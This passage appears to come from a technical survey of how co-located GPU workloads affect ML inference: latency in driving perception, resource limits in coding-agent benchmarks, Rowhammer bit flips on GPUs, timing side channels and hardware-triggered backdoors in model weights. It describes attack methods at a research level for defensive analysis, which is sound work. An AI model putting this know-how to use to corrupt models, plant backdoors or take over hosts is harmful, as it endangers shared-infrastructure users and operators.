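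### Accuracy when the delay counts

Late results can greatly reduce a system's measured accuracy. Li and colleagues showed this with driving videos at 30 frames a second. At each moment, they compared the detector's latest finished result with the true positions of cars, pedestrians and other objects. A box drawn correctly around an object in an old frame therefore counted as wrong if the object had since moved far enough.

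Average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, fell from 38.0 to 6.2 solely because the evaluation counted the delay. Predicting where objects would move and choosing more carefully which frames to process raised the score to 17.8. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, it reached only 20.3.

Li and colleagues deliberately ran only one GPU job at a time, so these scores measure the effect of delay but not the effect of a neighbouring workload. Even so, small variations in running time changed the score between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5%.

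*Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* (2023) is the most direct test of how other workloads on the same GPU affect a model. It scored 3D object detectors while the GPU also ran other perception tasks. The detectors' scores dropped steadily as they had less computing power. Their ranking also changed under different hardware constraints, so the most accurate detector in an ordinary test may not be the best choice for a busy GPU.

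Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give figures that show such a reversal in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, though they slowed the detectors with a weaker GPU, not a neighbouring workload. They score the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Score on an RTX 3090 | Score on a GTX 1060 |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.310 (2.4 frames per second) | 0.074 (0.3) |
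| BEVDet | 0.289 (12.6) | 0.254 (3.3) |
| StreamPETR | 0.391 (26.1) | 0.368 (6.4) |

BEVFormer scores higher than BEVDet on the faster GPU but much lower on the slower one. A fourfold slowdown lowers StreamPETR's score only slightly, so another workload sharing a fast GPU might not affect it much. But on a Jetson Orin, where StreamPETR ran at 2.1 frames a second, its score fell to 0.299. The researchers had retrained StreamPETR for each device's frame rate, and without retraining the drops would probably be larger.

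The retraining matters because many detectors also use information from earlier frames. Suppose a detector combines each frame with the last one it processed. If another workload slows the detector so much that it skips frame 3, it combines frame 4 with frame 2 instead. This changes the model's input, so it may find different objects in frame 4 even though its arithmetic is unchanged. Peng and colleagues identify these irregular gaps between frames as a source of error separate from the lateness of the result.

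They also built a detector that allows for both problems. It adjusts the earlier information for the time that has passed and predicts where objects will be when the result is ready. On the Jetson, it scored 0.353, compared with 0.334 for a detector they had sped up to 3.4 frames a second with TensorRT, so handling delay better can help more than a moderate increase in speed.

### Time limits and memory limits in coding benchmarks

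Coding agents depend on the machine they work on as well as the one that runs the model. A benchmark typically gives an agent a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of processor time and memory, and checks whether it completes a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the container's resources alone can change the score by 6 percentage points.

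Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out with typed commands, under six resource settings. The Claude model, its surrounding software and the tasks stayed the same. In the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of memory, while the most generous setting had no limit.

| Resources | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strictest setting |
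|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose faster than the crash rate fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

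These differences come mainly from memory limits, not delays. A process that exceeds its own limit is killed however fast the machine is, and neighbouring workloads don't cause that. A neighbour could have an effect if the system lets containers borrow spare memory, because the neighbour's memory use determines how much is left, but Anthropic didn't test this.

Time limits have a different effect, because the process keeps working but doesn't finish in time. Suppose an agent has an hour for a task that normally takes 50 minutes, with 100 steps of 30 seconds each. If heavy traffic slows the model's responses so that each step takes 40 seconds, the agent completes only 90 steps in the hour and fails, even if every response is as good as before. A time limit on a single command can also change what the model does next, because the model receives an error message instead of the command's output.

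Anthropic says time limits affect scores in some configurations but gives no figures. Its staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic changed the model's response time. If so, other users' work changed an agent's results, but the evidence is anecdotal.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, followed Anthropic's method and adjusted the time, processor and memory allowances. Agents now have eight hours for each task, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time. The score therefore depends less on how busy the machines are, but it no longer rewards speed.

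### Whether a late answer is a different output

These changes are a fault in the system's design, not in inference. The model returns the same answer for the same input, but the engineers chose to discard a late answer or act without it. If the work has no real deadline, they can fix this by limiting the number of steps instead of the time. A chess program that always examines 100,000 positions can choose the same move on a busy machine as on an idle one, only later.

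The objection is weaker for a car or a robot, because its surroundings keep changing while it computes. It must either wait for every result and act on old information, or act sooner on incomplete information. Designers can reduce the harm by predicting movement or reserving part of the GPU, but reserving resources slows other work. When Xu and colleagues protected a game's graphics from a language model on the same GPU, the model processed prompts at only 39–64% of its previous speed.

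Whether a neighbour has changed the output therefore depends on what counts as the output:

- If it is the set of numbers or the text that the model returns for one fixed input, delay alone never changes it.
- If it is what the system reports at a given moment, delay changes it whenever a result that would have been ready is not, and the previous result was different.
- If it is the action that the system takes or the score that it earns, delay changes it only when the late or missing result would have led to a different decision. A car that is already braking may keep braking either way.

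Li and colleagues use the second definition for their benchmark. They describe the benchmark as testing running code over a period of time instead of a function. Under that definition, an operator who wants to reproduce what a system reported needs the recorded video, a record of which frames the system processed, and the time each result was ready.

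## What an attacker on the same machine can change

An attacker who shares a machine with a model could try to cause any of these changes on purpose. Disturbing the model's timing can delay an answer, but it can change the answer only if the top choices are nearly tied and some step in the computation depends on timing or load. On some GPUs, the same attacker can do far more damage by flipping bits in memory. In one experiment, a single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to almost zero.

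### Co-tenants, users and operators

| Attacker | Controls | Must know | Can observe | Can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant who disturbs timing | Their own programs on the GPU | An input close to a tie, and that the model adds in arrival order | The model's answers while tuning the load | Flip that input's label in most runs, or delay any answer |
| Co-tenant who flips bits | Their own programs on the GPU | Where the memory is weak, and what the victim stores there | Errors in their own memory | Ruin a model, or take over the host |
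| User of the same server | Their own requests | The exact prompt, to aim at one answer | Their own answers and response times | Change the rounding of other users' requests |
| Host operator | Scheduling, hardware and software | Nothing secret | Everything that encryption doesn't hide | Any output, unless someone can check it |

A co-tenant is another customer who runs programs on the same GPU. The external workload attack is the clearest example of what a co-tenant can do through timing alone, but its requirements are hard to meet outside a laboratory. The attacker has to see the model's answer to the same input up to 100,000 times. Customers can't normally see each other's results, so the attacker would have to use the model's service as well as share its GPU. Without that access, the attacker can still slow the model down, which may be enough to make a robot or vehicle act on old information.

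A user of a shared language-model server can affect other people's answers without running any program on the machine. Sending many requests changes the batch size, and in the 2026 tests, ordinary changes in load or order altered 1% to 4% of final results. But the user can't see the other answers or choose how they change. An attacker who knew the victim's exact prompt could look for a batch size that changes the answer, since each batch size usually gives a repeatable result. They would then have to recreate that batch size at the right moment, while other users are also sending requests. The 2026 studies measured accidental changes, so they don't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

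The content of the attacker's requests matters only in certain designs, such as FP8 models that use one scale for the whole batch or servers that limit how many tokens each expert accepts.

The host operator controls scheduling but usually doesn't need to exploit it, because an operator who can read and write the model's memory can replace the weights or send a different answer. Numerical differences between runs become useful to a dishonest operator when someone else checks the results. Suppose a model scores a loan application, and the answer is "approve" in a batch of 8 and "reject" in a batch of 32. The operator can run both, return the preferred answer, and truthfully say that the approved model produced it. A checker who accepts small differences between runs would have to accept either answer.

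Alves and colleagues' service removes this freedom by requiring every byte to match a recomputation. Recording the batch size, as Cankaya suggests, helps only if the operator can't invent the record or choose the batch after seeing the answers.

### How reading memory can flip a neighbour's bits

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any number in it. The charge slowly leaks away, so the chip restores it at least every 32 milliseconds in the type of memory discussed here.

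Opening a row also disturbs the charge in nearby rows. One disturbance is harmless, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times before the chip next restores the charge, a weak cell nearby may lose or gain enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer.

The program reads only its own memory, so separate address spaces don't prevent the damage. They restrict which data a program can access but don't affect how the memory cells behave electrically. Many memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get around this protection.

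A flipped bit can change a number by a huge amount, unlike a reordered addition. The change stays in memory after the attacker stops and can affect every later inference that uses the number.

### One flipped bit in an image classifier

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show Rowhammer on a separate NVIDIA graphics card. The researchers searched four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits they could flip. Flipping the weakest one required opening a nearby row about 12,300 times between two refreshes. The same search on an A100 and an RTX 3080 found none.

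They then attacked five image classifiers whose weights were stored as 16-bit numbers. The effect depended almost entirely on which bit of a weight flipped. In slides on the attack, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar give the example of a weight of 0.5. If the highest bit of its exponent changes from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 32,768, which can overwhelm everything else the network computes.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
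|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |

The classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so these results are no better than guessing. They come from the most damaging of 50 attempts per model, each of which changed a different weight. On average, the most damaging of the first eight attempts had already removed more than 99% of the original accuracy.

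Two other flips hit less important bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Lin and colleagues found no flip that hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, though they expect a longer search would find one. By comparison, the external workload attack lowered a graph network's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on unaltered inputs.

The experiment favoured the attacker. Error correction was off, and the programs used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed space, which made it easier to place the victim's weights in vulnerable memory. Lin and colleagues also assumed time slices of 250 milliseconds, the default in some cluster software, whereas the driver's limit is about 2 milliseconds.

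Short time slices could prevent the attack if the victim keeps the GPU busy. In the experiment, the attack opened each row about 16,000 times between refreshes. An attacker who had the GPU for only half that time would manage about 8,000, which is below the 12,300 needed. But a model's weights usually stay in memory between requests, so this would protect them only some of the time. The calculation also applies only to the 2025 version of the attack, and later versions are much more intense.

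### Error correction and the later attacks

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. In 2025 this looked like an adequate defence, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on. On the A6000, ECC can repair any single flipped bit in a protected group, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

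Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC does not fully protect some GPUs. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land close enough together to defeat ECC's check bits.

The results depend on how many bits flip in the same group of 16 bytes:

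- The hardware repairs one flip, and the program continues with the right data.
- It can detect two flips but not repair them. On the GPUs tested, this stops every program and forces a reset.
- Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then "repairs" a fourth bit that was correct, and the program continues with wrong data.

Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on an A6000 with ECC on. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. That is about one GPU crash for every hour of hammering. The attack is therefore much more likely to crash a model on this GPU than to make it give a wrong answer without warning.

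Programs already running on the GPU can use the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds between detection and the crash. The CPU can't start new GPU work during that time, so an ordinary model would probably stop before it returned an answer.

An attacker can make better use of those 10 milliseconds by corrupting a page table, which records where each program's data is in physical memory. A changed entry can give the attacker access to someone else's memory. Lin and colleagues used this to gain full control of the host computer with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. They used a machine with a single tenant and didn't try to change a model's output, but someone who controls the host can replace the model or its answers without having to corrupt a particular weight.

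Three other attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had already used page tables to take over a host, but only when ECC was off. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* (2026), researchers found that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs they tested were vulnerable.

So far the problem seems limited to certain GPUs. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the type of memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. That doesn't prove those cards are safe, since the 2025 attack made the A6000 look much less vulnerable than it turned out to be. HBM cards may have better defences, or attacking them may require a different access pattern.

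### Bit flips in a shared language-model cache

A bit flip that reduces a classifier to guessing is easy to notice. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied a less obvious target, the cached data that vLLM reuses for requests that begin with the same text, such as an operator's standard instructions. These requests all read the same copy in GPU memory, and vLLM doesn't check whether that copy has changed.

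Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in this copy with software, so they could choose any position. They ran 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 150 for each of the 16 bits in a stored number. At 13 of the 16 positions, the text stayed coherent in more than 99% of trials, even when it changed. In one example, a description of an atom named "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became one named "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Only flips in the three highest exponent bits regularly produced nonsense.

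Many of these flips change a number only slightly. Flipping the lowest bit of a bfloat16 number changes it by less than 1%, about as much as ordinary rounding can. These flips probably change the text for the same reason that batching does. A reader who sees only the altered answer has no reason to suspect a fault.

Unlike a rounding difference, the flip keeps affecting new requests. Yamamoto and Matsuura followed 24,000 later requests across two models and found that the effect did not fade. It lasts until the server removes the cached text, which may take a long time if the text is popular. Requests that begin with different text are unaffected, so an operator who tests the server with such requests would find nothing wrong.

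These experiments measure what a bit flip would do, but not how easily an attacker could cause one. Yamamoto and Matsuura didn't use Rowhammer to flip bits in the cache, and a real attacker couldn't choose the bit as freely as they did. ECC would also repair any single flip. As a further defence, they added a checksum, a short number computed from the cached data that changes if any one bit does. The server checks it before each batch, which limits the damage to one batch and has almost no effect on speed.

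### Why most attacks on shared GPUs steal information

Most research on attacks between workloads that share a GPU is about learning secrets, which is easier than changing results. To learn a secret, the attacker only needs the victim's work to affect the timing of the attacker's own work, which happens under almost any form of sharing. The attacker can also average many noisy measurements, and doesn't need the victim's model to be close to a tie between possible outputs. To change a result, the attacker needs the victim's arithmetic to depend on the attacker's work, which it doesn't in most kernels.

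An attacker can learn about a neighbour's model from the time slices that Kim and colleagues measured. Different models use the GPU in different patterns, so a spy program could identify which of 20 image classifiers a neighbour was training using only the time it waited for each turn. Its average score was 94.4% on F1, a standard accuracy measure. The score fell to 50.2% in the worst case when the number of background programs changed after the attacker had collected reference patterns.

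An attacker using a different GPU can still learn about a model's answers. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU and a timing program on another in the same machine (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*). Both used the host's memory, so the model's transfers slowed the timing program's reads. The researchers could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly from the length of these slow periods (a correlation of 0.99). They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy, when its refusals were shorter than its other answers.

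The attack worked only when the model wrote to host memory steadily. A typical production set-up with short bursts of traffic didn't give the attacker enough information. Even in favourable conditions, the attack failed on about a third of newly started models, because the attacker couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the time-slice method to learn which rules an AI agent was following. The timing program and the model ran as separate processes in the same MIG partition. The timing program made the model take about three times as long, but the model gave the same output in all four repeats of every task, across 1,200 combinations of task and rule.

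That is close to the missing test of a language model running beside a known workload in another process. The model was a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model run with Hugging Face's software. Cankaya had found that this software adds numbers in a fixed order, so the result is what we would expect from the code. Still, most outputs were a single token, which can hide small changes in the scores. The timing program also used hardly any memory, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of interruptions. Fu and colleagues don't report comparing the outputs with those from an undisturbed GPU.

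### Inputs and models prepared to flip

Timing attacks are limited because few inputs naturally produce a near-tie between possible answers. An attacker could get around this by preparing an input or a model so that a tiny numerical difference decides the answer.

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for images that the same model would classify differently depending on which mathematics library did the arithmetic. They called these images Chimera examples. The search moves an image towards one label under the first library and another label under the second, until it lies in the narrow gap between the two decision boundaries. The results are valid 8-bit images, so someone could submit them as ordinary picture files.

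The search succeeded for 9% to 18% of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset when both libraries ran on CPUs, and for 95% to 96% when one of the two was NVIDIA's cuBLAS. On the larger photographs in ImageNet, it succeeded for 27% to 44% with two CPU libraries and for 100% when one was cuBLAS. The attacker needs full access to the model and both libraries.

A neighbour can't make a server switch from cuBLAS to a CPU library, so these success rates don't apply to a shared GPU. A neighbour might still cause cuBLAS or an autotuner to choose a different kernel. The resulting difference may be smaller, and Möller and colleagues didn't search for images that exploit it. They processed one image at a time to keep batching from adding other differences.

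Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, instead changed the model's weights slightly so that one chosen image received different labels on two types of GPU. They first moved the decision boundary close to the image, then tried many small changes, such as reordering the weights or flipping a few of their bits, until the two GPUs produced different labels. For nearly every pair of GPUs, the method succeeded in 94% or more of attempts on average, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A developer who tests such a model on one GPU would see nothing wrong, even with the chosen image.

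In one comparison, Möller and colleagues treated a whole A100 and a MIG partition of an A100 as separate platforms. Switching between them changed the label for two of the three models, while the third, ResNet-18, gave identical results on both. Demand from other customers that pushes a job into a smaller partition could therefore trigger a backdoor of this kind. This is an inference, since the researchers chose the platform themselves.

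Batch size also affected whether the backdoors worked. They were built for a batch size of one and then tested with larger batches. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the backdoor still worked nearly every time, about half or a fifth of the time, or almost never. Other users' requests could therefore disable a backdoor by accident, by making the batch larger. Someone could presumably also build a backdoor that works only in large batches, which an attacker could then trigger by sending many requests.

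Neither paper tested a co-located workload. The external workload attack comes close, because the researchers also ran their tuned workload beside inputs they had pushed towards a decision boundary. An attacker who can supply the model could make it misbehave without a co-located workload, by planting a backdoor that responds to a pattern in the input. But the advantage of a numerical trigger is that the input looks normal and the fault is hard to reproduce.

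Both attacks are easy to disrupt. When cuBLAS was compared with CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, adding tiny noise derived from a secret key to every input cut the success rate of Chimera examples from 95% to zero. One more training step removed at least 94% of the backdoors. Using a fixed-order kernel and keeping the batch size and GPU configuration constant also leaves a neighbour no numerical difference to exploit, but the prepared input or model may still produce the wrong label every time.

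### What isolation protects against

| Protection | Changed arithmetic | Bit flips | Timing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive GPU | Stops neighbours on the GPU | Stops direct attacks on the model's GPU memory | Host memory can still leak |
| Separate MIG partitions | Should stop reordering, but partition size matters | Should stop direct attacks | Stopped the tested probe, but power can still leak |
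| Error correction | No effect | Repairs single flips | No effect |
| Confidential computing | No general promise | Stops neighbours if one customer has the whole GPU | No general promise |

An exclusive GPU removes most of the risk from co-tenants, because no one else's kernels can delay the model's thread blocks and no one else's data shares its memory. The rest of the machine may still be shared, as the host-memory attack by Song and colleagues shows. When they placed the two GPUs' traffic on separate memory controllers, the slowdown fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. An attacker on another GPU can also be a threat if they use Rowhammer to take over the shared host.

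Lin and colleagues argue in *GPUHammer* that MIG prevents one customer from flipping another's bits because it keeps their data out of the same memory bank, but they didn't test this. The evidence on timing is better. Fu and colleagues ran their timing program in a neighbouring partition and detected no activity. In a separate experiment, though, they sent a signal between partitions by varying the card's power use. MIG therefore blocks the time-slice attack but doesn't hide everything a neighbour does.

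Error correction (ECC) is worth having on cards with GDDR6 memory, even though it no longer stops every attack. It repairs most bit flips and turns most of the rest into crashes, which an operator will notice. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also reveal an attack before it succeeds. But customers can't always turn ECC on. For *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues rented three of their four GPUs from a cloud provider that gave them no way to do so. ECC also doesn't prevent the rounding differences that come from adding numbers in a different order, because they aren't memory errors.

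Confidential computing aims to protect a customer from the host operator as well as from other customers. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it, so that the operator can't read the data or secretly alter it. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's version assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so customers don't share a GPU.

Confidential virtual machines usually don't guarantee scheduling or protect against denial of service. The operator still decides when the virtual machine's processors run, and can pause it or give it less time. These designs also offer attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software are in use. A customer can use it to check that the right model is running, but not how busy the machine was or which requests shared a batch. If the software drops late camera frames or chooses the kernel by batch size, it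 will do the same inside a confidential virtual machine, and the attestation checks will still pass.

None of these four protections stops users of the same server from affecting each other's rounding, because their requests reach the model through its normal interface and the server puts them in one batch. To prevent this effect, the operator needs batch-invariant kernels, a check like the one in LLM-42, or a separate copy of the model for each customer.
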